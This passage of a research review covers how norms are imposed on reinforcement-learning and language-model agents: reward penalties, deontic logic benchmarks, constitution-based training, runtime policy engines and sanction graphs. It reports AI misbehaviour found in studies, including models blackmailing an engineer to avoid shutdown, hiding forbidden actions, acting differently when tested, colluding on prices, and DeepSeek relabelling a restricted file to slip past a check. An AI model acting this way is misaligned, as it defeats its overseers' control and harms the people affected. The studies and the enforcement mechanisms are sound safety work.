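Sampling can also miss good penalties. For the set that combines the hungry and vegetarian norms, Neufeld and colleagues tested a second combination of penalties, which cut DQN's violations of the hungry norm from 0.173 to 0.078 per game and its violations of the vegetarian norm from 0.206 to 0.052. DQN still won almost the same share of games. In the same set, a higher b slightly improved compliance with the hungry norm but made compliance with the vegetarian norm much worse.

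They then trained DQN on greyscale images of the game. The automata still received correct labels from the game, so this tested whether the agent could learn from images, but not whether a program could detect violations in them. With the vegan norm, the agents had 0.0009 violations per game and won 88% of games. They violated the vegetarian norm more often than agents trained on features, because scared ghosts turn pale and are hard to tell apart. With the hungry norm, they won 65% of games on average and 86% in the best trial. Training failed for the sets that combine the hungry and vegan norms. The penalty for eating a ghost is immediate, but the penalty for not eating one arrives only when the score reaches 100, long after the agent has missed its chances.

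Neufeld and colleagues also compared the feature-based agents with policy fixes and with OFTEN-DEEPRL, the version of policy fixes for neural networks. With policy fixes, agents violated the vegan norm 0.19 times per game, and with OFTEN-DEEPRL 0.06 times, both well above the bolts' figures. The results were closer on the vegetarian norms, where OFTEN-DEEPRL had 0.03 violations, between PPO's 0.024 and DQN's 0.053. Its average score of 1,139 was also between theirs. The bolts needed more training steps but did not need an abstract model of the game.

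These are averages over sampled games, and they lack the guarantees of the ordered bolts. PPO's rate of 0.005 still amounts to about 960 violations in 200,000 games. Nothing shows that the penalties are the best available, that the agents have learned optimal behaviour, or that their violation rate would stay low in a different maze.

### Norms as constraints on improvement

Another approach keeps the norm out of the reward. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, look for the policy with the highest reward among those that fulfil an obligation. They build on Horty's STIT logic but rank actions by expected value, so the obligations depend on probabilities. For example, an obligation can require the agent to ensure that it has at least a 0.85 probability of reaching a goal without first entering a hazard.

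Their algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the obligation. It goes through the states one at a time and calculates each action's probability of satisfying the condition from there. It discards the actions whose probability is below the threshold, and switches to the remaining action with the highest expected reward if that is an improvement. It stops when a full pass changes nothing.

Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that, without random exploration, the algorithm ends with a policy that satisfies the obligation and cannot be improved by any single permitted change. However, the published check does not ensure that the policy keeps satisfying the obligation. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a robot reaches a junction with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails. If its route from the junction always succeeds, its overall chance of success is 0.5. The check would also accept a more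 rewarding route that succeeds with probability 0.6, because 0.6 is above the threshold at the junction. The overall chance would then fall to 0.3. Recalculating the probability from the starting state before accepting each change would prevent this.

A policy that no single change can improve may be far from the best. In a model with four states, the algorithm found the best policy. In one with six states, where a robot moves around a grid, it stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, when the best policy had a value of 78.71. Random exploration sometimes helped it escape such policies. In a test with a hazard to avoid, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy, and too much exploration prevented the algorithm from settling on a policy.

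With this approach, the designer does not have to tune penalties, and no amount of reward can justify falling below the threshold. But the algorithm uses transition probabilities, so it needs a model of the environment, as does the calculation of penalties for ordered bolts. Makarova and Abbas do not address norm conflicts. The threshold also allows some failures without specifying what should follow them. A robot that may enter a hazard in 15% of its runs would need a separate obligation to sound a warning when it does.

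## Language models and norms stated in words

Restraining bolts and normative supervisors need someone to write each norm in a formal language and to supply the labels it mentions. A language model can start from an ordinary sentence, such as "Robots must stay out of the ward between 22:00 and 06:00". The hospital could use this sentence in three ways:

- As an instruction: the hospital puts the sentence in the model's prompt, and the model takes it into account when choosing an action.
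- As training material: the developer trains the model on text that expresses the norm, so that the model follows it without a reminder.
- As a source text: the model translates the sentence into a formal rule, such as Night ⇒ O ¬InWard, and another program applies the rule.

An instruction is useful only if the model draws the right conclusions from it in each new situation. Researchers have used short logical problems to test whether models do this.

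### Inferences about obligation and permission

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) compares normative inferences with epistemic ones, which concern what is certain or possible. The two kinds can share a logical form, as in "You must answer, so you may answer" and "It is certain to rain, so it is possible that it will rain".

In the first task, each model read one premise and judged whether a conclusion followed from it. The task had 640 normative problems and 480 epistemic ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no worked examples. All five models date from 2024, so they are several generations old.

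| Model | All normative problems | All epistemic problems | Obligatory, so permitted | Not permitted, so not obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 93.8 | 56.7 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4 | 84.8 | 38.3 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.8 | 91.7 | 81.7 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3 | 76.0 | 38.3 | 86.7 |
| Phi-4 | 82.5 | 92.1 | 68.3 | 93.3 |

The inferences in the last two columns are logically equivalent, so a consistent reasoner accepts both or neither. The step from obligation to permission is axiom D of standard deontic logic, yet GPT-4o accepted it in only slightly more than half of the problems.

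Some of these errors may come from the benchmark's wording. One problem asks whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". GPT-4o answered that it does not, because "can choose to" suggests that the person may also decline. Many English speakers would agree. But "can choose to" is only one of the benchmark's five phrases for permission, so it probably does not explain all the failures.

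GPT-4o's score on the normative problems rose to 97.0% when the prompt included a solved example of each pattern. One example was Ross's letter, whose inference is valid in standard deontic logic but counted as invalid by the benchmark. GPT-4o's score on problems of this pattern rose from 40% to 100%. Ozeki and colleagues caution that such gains may come from matching the form of the examples. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its overall score only to 85.3%.

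The content of a problem also affected the answers, although it has no bearing on logical validity. GPT-4o solved 94.0% of the normative problems that agreed with common sense, 87.3% of those with invented words such as "flibbertigibbet", and 72.3% of those that contradicted common sense, for instance by denying any obligation to care for one's children. The paper calls Phi-4 an exception, but its detailed results show the same effect: Phi-4 solved 88.0% of the problems that agreed with common sense and 75.9% of those that contradicted it. A model may therefore be more likely to misapply a hospital rule that sounds strange out of context.

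The second task used syllogisms, which have two premises. GPT-4o did better here on norms (78.3%) than on certainty (62.9%), so neither subject was consistently harder. Negation caused more trouble. Without worked examples, GPT-4o always concluded correctly from "all first-year students must submit assignments" that a particular first-year student must submit them. It was right only two-thirds of the time on problems of the reverse form, such as "Mia is not required to submit assignments, so she is not a first-year student".

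GPT-4o had particular difficulty with the fallacy of denying the antecedent. If first-year students must submit assignments and Mia is not a first-year student, it does not follow that she need not submit any, because another rule may require her to. An agent that made this mistake at the hospital would conclude at noon that it could enter the ward, even if a quarantine rule forbade it.

*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests newer open-weight models on a puzzle that resembles a monitor's job. The rule is that the guard must unlock the door if it is sunny. Four cards read "Sunny", "Rainy", "Guard unlocking the door" and "Guard leaving", each with the missing information on the back. To find violations, the model should turn over "Sunny" and "Guard leaving". In this example, the larger gpt-oss model and two Qwen3 models chose correctly. Gemma 3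 27B and Llama 3.3 70B instead checked the guard unlocking the door, who cannot be breaking the rule. One example does not give error rates, but it shows that some models released in 2025 still made this basic mistake.

### The effect of "must" and "should"

A prompt usually mixes duties with advice, and a model has to tell them apart. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested whether models do this by meaning or by looking for words such as "must", "ought to", "should" and "have to". They gave models 445 descriptions of duties and 445 everyday sentences that expressed no obligation, and asked which were deontic. They then added one of the words and asked again.

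GPT-4o classified 2% of the everyday sentences as obligations without the added words and 98% with them. "Must not" had the same effect. Across the models, "must" produced false obligations in an average of 86% of everyday sentences and "have to" in 64%. People also respond to these words, but less strongly. Human ratings of everyday sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 5, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

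GPT-4o also missed most real duties that lacked a keyword, recognising only 6% of them, compared with 99% once the keyword was present. This could be the more serious error when a prompt relies on the model to notice implied duties.

The wording of the question probably explains part of the effect, since a model might reasonably label any sentence with "must" as deontic because of its grammar. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence required compliance in all cases, three of the models, including GPT-4o, almost never answered yes for everyday sentences, with or without the keyword, but other models still did. The keywords also made no consistent difference in 110 scenarios in which somebody could not fulfil an obligation and the model had to judge whether the obligation still applied. The bias is therefore well established for labelling sentences, but less so for deciding what to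 do.

To reduce these errors, Park and colleagues added four labelled examples to the prompt and told the model to explain its reasoning. Two of the examples expressed obligations and two did not, and each was labelled by its meaning, regardless of its wording. Averaged over six models, false obligations fell from 88% to 41% with the examples alone and to 28% with reasoning as well, while the models still recognised 95% of real duties. For GPT-4o, the examples alone cut the rate from 62% to 6%, and adding reasoning did not lower it further (8%). The models tested, which included Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2, were from the same generation as those in the logic benchmark.

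Models use words of obligation much less than people do when they write. According to *The Deontic Gap* (2026), people giving advice used these words about 48 to 51 times per 10,000 words, while eleven models used them 13 to 34 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar shortfall in fiction. This could matter when one agent summarises the rules for another, since a duty reworded as a suggestion may lose its force. The word counts alone do not show that this happens.

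### Training on a written constitution

A developer can also use a written document to shape the model itself. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and is the final authority for the company's other guidance and training. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote the January edition, which also credits several Claude models as authors. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how Anthropic uses the 20,000-word text in supervised and reinforcement learning.

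Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe the main steps:

1. The developer generates documents that discuss the constitution, and stories about AIs that act in accordance with it. The model learns to continue these texts, as it did with ordinary text in its original training.
2. The model learns from example conversations. To produce them, another model drafts a reply and then rewrites it with the relevant part of the constitution in view.
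3. In reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards for its responses, and the developer tries to make these rewards consistent with the constitution.

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to correct a fault in the Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competing AI's work or framed someone for a crime. Most of the earlier safety training consisted of conversations without tools, and the researchers concluded that it did not cover situations in which the model acts on its own.

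The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in the dilemmas after several kinds of additional training. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
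| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the advice conversations, the person faces the dilemma and the model only talks to them, so this training looks much less like the test. It achieved the same result with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on a broader automated audit. The result depended on the quality of the replies. When the researchers didn't rewrite them to fit the constitution, misbehaviour was 19%.

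Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Such training can leave a developer worse off, because the test no longer reveals a fault that remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

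Training on documents and stories also improved behavior in the dilemmas, although the texts were not about blackmail. Together they reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to the practice conversations also helped, even when the tools were not useful for the task.

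Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on documents about a different specification of how a model should behave, and then gave both the same examples of good behaviour. The models generalised to different values. This suggests that documents help by showing the model which norm the developer intends. Examples alone can fit several norms, as the records of the robot that woke patients did.

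But the method does not always work so well. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December account of his team's work at Anthropic, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

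The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues compared many variants, mostly on older and smaller models and with a limited set of tests, and reported which ones generalised. They also found a gap of the kind Lindsey describes. Models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and the gap remained even in Opus 4.5. It seems that training on reasons generalises better than training on examples of correct conduct, but that a developer cannot assume it will work in a given new situation.

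### Translating rules into programs

If a model translates a norm into logic, a solver can apply it the same way every time, and people can read the translation. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this on 6,232 questions about United States federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. The model receives the rules and the facts of a case and writes a logic program in Prolog, which a solver runs to get the answer. For comparison, the model also answers without writing a program.

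The table gives scores on the hardest questions, which Dou and colleagues selected separately. The prompts for Prolog included worked examples. The first two rows show the percentage of correct amounts. The other rows show macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to both possible answers, so a model cannot do well by always choosing the same one.

| Question | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, Prolog | Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Prolog |
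|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 20.7 | 17.1 | 41.2 | 21.6 |
| Baggage fees | 29.9 | 77.9 | 6.2 | 85.8 |
| Claims about tax | 25.8 | 24.3 | 70.0 | 28.7 |
| Immigration appeals | 58.3 | 37.6 | 7.2 | 63.1 |
| Housing law | 17.4 | 41.1 | 32.1 | 42.9 |

Translation helped greatly with baggage fees, where every case uses the same policy and worked examples show how to encode it. Without those examples, GPT-5.2's score fell to 2.5%. For tax, translation with examples was no better than a direct answer and sometimes much worse. The older model o3 got the best result on tax owed, 44.4%, by writing Prolog without examples. Each hard set has 28 to 80 questions, so the margins of error are often more than ten points either way. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

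Dou and colleagues also examined the Prolog errors in cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 all failed on every attempt. The typical error depended on the subject:

- Housing law: more than 90% of errors came from applying the wrong rule.
- Tax owed: with worked examples, 42% came from encoding the facts wrongly, such as a person's filing status, and 31% from the wrong rule.
- Baggage fees: with worked examples, all the remaining errors were numerical.
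- Immigration appeals: with worked examples, the wrong rule and programming bugs each caused about 42%.

The study does not count lost exceptions separately. A program that omitted an exception would probably fall under "wrong rule", and the error would be hard to notice because the program would still run. For example, if a model translated the night ban without the emergency permission, the program would give correct answers on ordinary nights but keep the robot out in an emergency. Models failed to give a usable answer more often when they wrote Prolog than when they answered directly, but many of their programs ran and produced the wrong result.

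The scoring also has a weakness as a test of translation. A program counts as correct if it answers one case correctly, even if it would mishandle another case under the same rule. This is reasonable for a benchmark in which the model writes a new program for each case. But a hospital would want to translate its rules once and use them for years, so it would need to test each translation on cases that trigger every exception.

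Dou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, on correct programs and then with reinforcement learning. This raised its score on baggage fees with worked examples from 15.9% to 60.4%, but its score on tax owed never reached 10%. A translation into defeasible deontic logic would also have to state which rule prevails when rules conflict, and the text of a regulation often leaves this out.

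### Relying on norms in plain language

The main advantage of leaving norms in ordinary language is that they can cover more situations. Institutions already publish their rules this way, and a language model can interpret "ward" or "emergency" without a hand-written list of what each word covers. If a patient collapses in the doorway, the model may recognise that the ban should give way, even if nobody foresaw the case. A written norm can also include its purpose, and the experiments on advice and constitutions suggest that models generalise better when they learn the reasons for a norm.

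The same flexibility means that nobody can prove what the model will do. In the announcement that Zac and Drake repost in *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. A theorem about a normative supervisor holds only if the supervisor's labels and rules are correct, but an engineer can check those assumptions one at a time. If a language model enters the ward, the engineer has no separate rule to inspect to find out why, and deleting a sentence from the prompt may not remove a habit the model learned in training.

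Auditors therefore depend on tests, which have limits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether models follow the principles in its Model Spec, the company's counterpart to a constitution, and notes that nobody can test every situation. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In one study, OpenAI found that models that often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Still, models that scored better in the tests tended to behave better in real use. Reading a model's written reasoning helps less than it used to because, according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models could.

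For norms that call for judgement, such as how to treat a distressed visitor, a sentence and its reasons are probably the best guidance available. But the hospital can state exactly when the night ban applies, and a single breach may matter. It therefore has good reason to have a separate program check each request to enter the ward, even if the model also reads the ban in its prompt.

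## Enforcing norms on language-model agents from outside

A separate program can inspect a language-model agent's tool calls before they run and refuse any that would break the night ban by sending the robot to the ward at 02:00 without an emergency. The check works the same way whether the model misread the ban, ignored it or followed a malicious instruction hidden in a document. Engineers call this program a policy engine, where "policy" means a set of norms, not a learned policy.

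### Extract, evaluate, apply

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, describe an engine called AgenticRei. Its norms are written in Rei, an older language for permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation. The engine handles every tool call, and every message to another agent, in three steps:

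1. Extract: a program turns the call into a triple of subject, action and resource, such as (agent 7, install, server 12). It discards any credential whose issuer the norms do not trust.
2. Evaluate: a reasoning program looks for norms that match the triple. It returns "permit", "prohibit" or "deny by default", and adds any obligation that comes with a permission. If no norm matches, or the program fails, the answer is "deny by default".
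3. Apply: the software around the agent either runs the call or returns a message that explains the violation. The language model has no part in this decision.

In one example, agents may install software on a company's managed servers, but the permission carries a duty to notify the chief information security officer. When an agent asks to install a database program, the engine finds the permission, confirms that the server is managed, and returns "permit" with the duty. The software runs the installation and adds the duty's text to the result the agent reads. Another component records the duty with a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it.

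The engine guarantees that the duty comes into force, but not that the agent fulfils it. Joshi and colleagues write that the agent may install the software only if it accepts the duty, but their procedure does not wait for acceptance. The software is already on the server by the time the agent reads about the duty. The engine thus regiments the prohibitions but can only enforce the duties. It also needs evidence that the officer received the notice, for which Joshi and colleagues plan to use signed receipts from the officer's own system.

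Their export example adds a conflict between two norms. One prohibits agents from exporting regulated datasets, and the other permits the export if the agent holds a credential from the company's compliance authority. A separate statement ranks the permission above the prohibition, so an agent with that credential may export the data. If the credential comes from anyone else, the extractor discards it and the engine refuses the export.

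The ranking works like the superiority relation in defeasible deontic logic, but this example does not need it. The engine denies whatever the norms do not explicitly permit, so it would block the same exports even without the prohibition and the ranking. Both would matter if, for instance, another norm gave project members a general permission to export their own data.

Under default denial, an omission from the rules can also block actions that should be allowed. In a third example, a payments agent needs approval from the treasury for high-value transactions. The published rules permit payments only with that approval, so taken literally, they also block the small payments that the agent should be able to make on its own. A company would notice this mistake on the first day, but it might not notice a permission that was too broad.

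In preliminary measurements on one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, and the query itself took less than 1. The engine is fast partly because it works out the consequences of its class hierarchy when it loads the norms. For example, a ban on reading protected health information also covers treatment plans if the hierarchy lists them as a type of that information.

The prototype simulates the credential check by comparing the issuer's name with a list of trusted names. It does not verify a cryptographic signature, so a forged credential could pass. Joshi and colleagues were still connecting the engine to production software for agents. They measured speed but not how often the extractor identifies actions correctly. Identifying an action is difficult when one tool can do many things. For example, an agent permitted to run commands on a server could use one to install software,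 and the duty to notify would arise only if the extractor recognised the command as an installation.

### Obligations in an older standard

XACML, an access-control standard from the industry body OASIS, can express obligations, although Joshi and colleagues claim in their abstract that existing languages, including XACML, cover only permissions and prohibitions. In *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), one program decides on each request and another, the enforcement point, carries out the decision. A rule can attach obligations to a permission, and the enforcement point may then grant access only if it understands the obligations and "can and will discharge" them. One of the standard's examples, which has the same form as the installation rule, lets a physician write to a patient's medical record provided that the patient receives an email.

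XACML and AgenticRei differ mainly in who has the duty. In XACML, the enforcement point sends the email itself, and the standard describes it as doing so before it grants access. AgenticRei leaves the notification to the agent. Since a language model may fail to carry out a duty, XACML offers the stronger guarantee wherever ordinary software can do what the duty requires. AgenticRei is better suited to duties that only the agent can fulfil, such as explaining why it needed the software.

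Later in their paper, Joshi and colleagues describe the gap more accurately. XACML treats obligations as instructions to the enforcement point and does not track deadlines or fulfilment. It also gives each set of rules a general method for resolving conflicts. Under "deny overrides", for instance, one refusal outweighs any number of permissions. The closest standard equivalent to ranking two particular rules is to list them in order and apply the first that matches, though users can define their own methods.

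OASIS is still developing XACML. Its draft *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) separates XACML's model from its original file format. The draft of XACML 4.0 still includes obligations, and it uses one element for both obligations and optional advice.

### Rules about sequences of calls

AgenticRei checks each call separately, whereas *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that checks the agent's whole history. An engineer writes a pattern that defines the permitted sequences of tool calls. The pattern can store a value from one call, such as a server name, and compare it with a value in a later call. The system permits a new call only if the history plus that call is still the beginning of a permitted sequence.

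With such a pattern, an engineer could require the agent to notify the security officer before it installs anything, and the system would refuse the installation until the notice appeared in the history. A duty to notify afterwards is harder to impose. The system could refuse all other calls until the agent sent the notice, but an agent that made no more calls after the installation would never break the pattern. AgenticRei covers this case with a deadline.

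Some conditions, such as whether a message is about work, are too vague for an exact pattern. Sapien uses a language model to classify these. Engineers can then write rules about many more situations, but the system's decisions in those situations again depend on a model's judgement.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that checks of this kind can increase the share of tasks that agents complete. It tested small programs that inspect the details of a tool call and the state of a database before the call runs. The programs helped because they stopped errors that would have silently corrupted the database and made the task impossible to finish.

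### A public ladder of sanctions

Checking calls one at a time cannot prevent harm that arises from a pattern of lawful decisions. If two companies' agents each gradually stop selling what the other sells, every decision may look like ordinary business, but customers eventually face two monopolies. Two companion papers titled *Institutional AI* propose a governance graph for such cases. One sets out the framework and the other tests it in a simulated market.

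A governance graph has a set of states Q, which describe an agent's standing, and a set of signals Σ that a monitor can observe. A function δ: Q × Σ → Q determines the next state, so that δ(Active, violation) might be Warned. Each state specifies which actions remain available to the agent. The simplest graph has only an active and a suspended state, and treats a minor lapse like a serious breach. The version in the experiment escalates more gradually:

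- Active: the firm trades normally.
- Warned: the firm receives a public notice but pays nothing.
- Fined: the firm loses 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum fine of $200. The rate rises with repeated violations.
- Suspended: the firm must stop producing for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

A firm can recover from every sanction, so even one that is losing all its profit has a reason to change. Warnings and suspensions expire. After two rounds of better conduct, a fined firm earns a credit that it can use to lower its fine by one level. It can also return to the active state through a short period of probation.

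A public file called the manifest contains the states, transitions and fines. It expresses norms in the grammar of institutions, with the sanction as the "or else". A program called the Oracle compares public market data with fixed thresholds and opens a case when it detects a likely violation. Another program, the Controller, can then change the firm's state, but only through a transition listed in the manifest. The Controller records the case, the evidence and the sanction in a log whose entries nobody can alter. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the manifest, so an auditor can check which version of the rules was in force.

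### Two firms and two products

The experiment used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two language-model agents each ran a firm and tried to maximise its long-run profit. Both firms could make products A and B. In the basic setting, A cost the first firm 40 per unit and the second firm 50, and these costs were reversed for B. The agents could not talk to each other, but they saw up to 30 previous rounds and kept notes.

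The experiment copied its market from an earlier study, which set the price of each product at 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total output of that product. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's, it produces 46.7 units of the product that costs it less to make and 26.7 of the other. Both prices are then 63.3, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If the firms collude, with each producing 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, both prices rise to 70, customers get fewer units, and each firm earns 1,800, about a quarter more.

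The researchers compared three conditions. The first had no governance. In the second, the prompt contained a "constitution" that banned collusion, market division and restricting output, but nobody enforced it. In the third, the governance graph was in force. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which gave six pairings. The researchers ran each pairing 15 times per condition, for 90 runs per condition, and placed each run in a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

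| Outcome | No governance | Prompt-only ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The governance graph lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The prompt-only ban had no reliable effect. With the ban, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. No run reached tier 0, even under the graph.

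### How close the detector is to the outcome

The Oracle looks for four signals. The first two are that the firms change their output together and that their outputs stay too alike. The other two are concentration and specialisation, which also determine the collusion tier. Concentration is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if two firms share the market equally and 1 if one firm has all of it. Specialisation measures how unevenly a firm divides its output between products.

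The graph therefore fined firms for scoring high on the same measures used to judge its success. The notices also told firms to "diversify across commodities". A fined firm could get relief only if concentration was 0.65 or lower, which, in the market described above, is too low to put a run in either of the two highest tiers.

The result is meaningful despite this overlap, because dividing the market was how agents colluded in the earlier study, and they did much less of it under the graph. But the result shows only that firms respond to penalties on these measures, and a low tier does not guarantee competition. In the same market, each firm could make 30 units of each product. Both prices would be 70, as under full collusion, and each firm would earn 1,500, which is more than it earns by competing. Because the firms would have equal shares and neither would specialise, the run would be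 in tier 0. The Oracle might detect that their outputs were suspiciously similar, but the outcome measure would not register any collusion.

*Institutional AI* acknowledges that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds. The fall in profits is not an independent check, because fines reduce profits even if prices stay the same. Comparing prices and total output across the three conditions would show more directly whether customers benefited.

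### Notices or fines

Firms under the governance graph received information as well as fines. In every round, the prompt told each firm its current status, any penalties, how to regain good standing and its rival's standing. Firms under the prompt-only ban read the same general text every time. Either the notices or the fines could therefore have caused the difference in results.

The fines were large enough to deter collusion without advice. In the market described above, a fine at the lowest rate takes 630 of a colluding firm's 1,800, while collusion brings in only about 356 more than competition. By the deterrence condition, collusion becomes less profitable than competition if the Controller fines the firm in at least 57% of the rounds in which it colludes. Over the 90 runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had no enforcement. Firms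 were therefore sanctioned often, but these counts don't show whether they would have reacted to the notices alone.

Researchers could separate the two effects by sending the same notices without collecting fines, or by collecting fines without giving advice. *Institutional AI* varied the prominence of the fines and the timing of credits while choosing its settings, but it does not report how much each contributed.

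*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) provides separate evidence that information can change behaviour when the mechanism stays the same. In its experiment, four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and each request was capped at 30. Among agents that needed less than 30 units and were instructed to maximise everyone's welfare, 2 of 256 requests were for exactly 30 when the cap was hidden and 16 of 256 when it was visible. Adding an instruction to request only what they needed reduced this to zero. Showing the cap slightly increased excessive requests, so a notice can also make conduct worse.

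### A prompt that worked

Abdullah X also reports a contrary result about prompts. In a second experiment, an agent at organisation Alpha has a confidential file and needs a specialist to work on it. Sending the file to a specialist at organisation Beta is worth 10 points, but the agent may not do so without approval. If it gets approval, the same route is worth 9 points. Keeping the work inside Alpha is worth between 2 and 10 points, depending on the scenario. Four models faced the same scenarios under six arrangements:

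| Arrangement | Violations in 384 runs | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 86.5% |
| Brief rule in the prompt | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed rule in the prompt | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule and the file's original permission in the prompt | 7 | 93.5% |
| Program that checks the file's current label | 22 | 93.2% |
| Program that checks the original restriction | 0 | 95.6% |

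The detailed prompt did as well as the better program, which seems to contradict the Cournot experiment. Differences between the tasks probably explain this. Sending a file to Beta is a single act that a model can recognise as forbidden, and asking for approval loses only one point. Dividing a market takes many rounds and is very profitable, and the ban also included an instruction to each firm to maximise its own profit. This explanation is a guess, because neither experiment isolates these factors.

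The detailed prompt also had an advantage over the weaker program because it included a warning that relabelling, translating or summarising a file does not lift the restriction. The weaker program relied on the file's current label, which an ordinary step such as relabelling could change to "allowed" in a quarter of the scenarios. All 22 violations under this program occurred in those scenarios, 18 of them with DeepSeek V3.2. In one run, DeepSeek identified that the restriction blocked the more valuable route, relabelled the file and sent it to Beta. The agents also had information about which label the program would check. For these reasons, Abdullah X does not treat the results as a general comparison of prompts and programs.

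The detailed prompt and the better program both resulted in no violations, but for different reasons. No agent given the prompt tried to send the file unlawfully. With the program, agents tried in 51 runs, and the program blocked every attempt. In 44 of those runs, the agent then found a lawful way to complete the task. If a different model attempted a violation under the prompt alone, nothing would stop it. Zero violations in 384 runs is also compatible with a true violation rate of almost 1%.

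Only one agent made decisions in this experiment, so the program had a short history to track. Restrictions are harder to trace when several agents copy and combine files. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a rule language for this problem. A rule can refer to an event's origins through any number of earlier steps, including steps by other agents. An engineer could use it to forbid sending out anything derived, even indirectly, from a confidential file.

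### Sanctions that create new incentives

Rules about who bears a loss can cause harm. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) ran 33,924 games in which three agents shared 12 units of wealth and had to contribute enough of it to reach a common target. The games differed only in the rule for what happened after a failure. Four rules eliminated one agent, either the poorest, the richest, one chosen at random or one the agents voted out. The fifth put nobody at risk until the end, when it eliminated all three if they had not reached the target.

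For each of the seven models Chen tested, the average share of agents eliminated differed by 22 to 58 percentage points between the safest and the least safe rule. But the safest rule varied from model to model. Eliminating the richest agent worked best for Gemini 3 Pro and worst for four of the other models. A designer who has tuned sanctions on one model therefore needs to retest them before switching to another. The Cournot experiment is somewhat reassuring, since the same graph worked for all six pairings, but those pairings used only three models.

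The wording of the rule also mattered. GPT-5.1 agents let an elimination happen in 81% of games when the text said the poorest agent would be eliminated, but in 22% when it did not reveal who would be eliminated, although the payoffs were identical. Withholding this information protected the poorest agent only temporarily, because agents that played repeatedly worked out the rule from earlier eliminations.

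This is a possible problem for governance graphs, which make every agent's standing public. Outsiders need that information to audit the system, but a firm can also use it to see when its rival is close to suspension. In a market with two firms, suspending one gives the other a monopoly until the suspension ends, so a firm could profit from provoking the sanction. Suspensions were rare in the Cournot experiment, partly because the Controller refused 244 requests for them when the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough.

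An institution can also refuse invalid acts instead of punishing them, as the fish auction does with late bids. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tests this in a simulated settlement whose residents draw water, mine ore and carry goods. A central ledger accepts an act only if it fits the actual state of the settlement. When a language model replaced the residents' original rule-based programs, the ledger still never accepted the same piece of work twice. It also accepted no false claims that a duty was complete, but all 2,581 of the model's claims were true, so there were none to reject.

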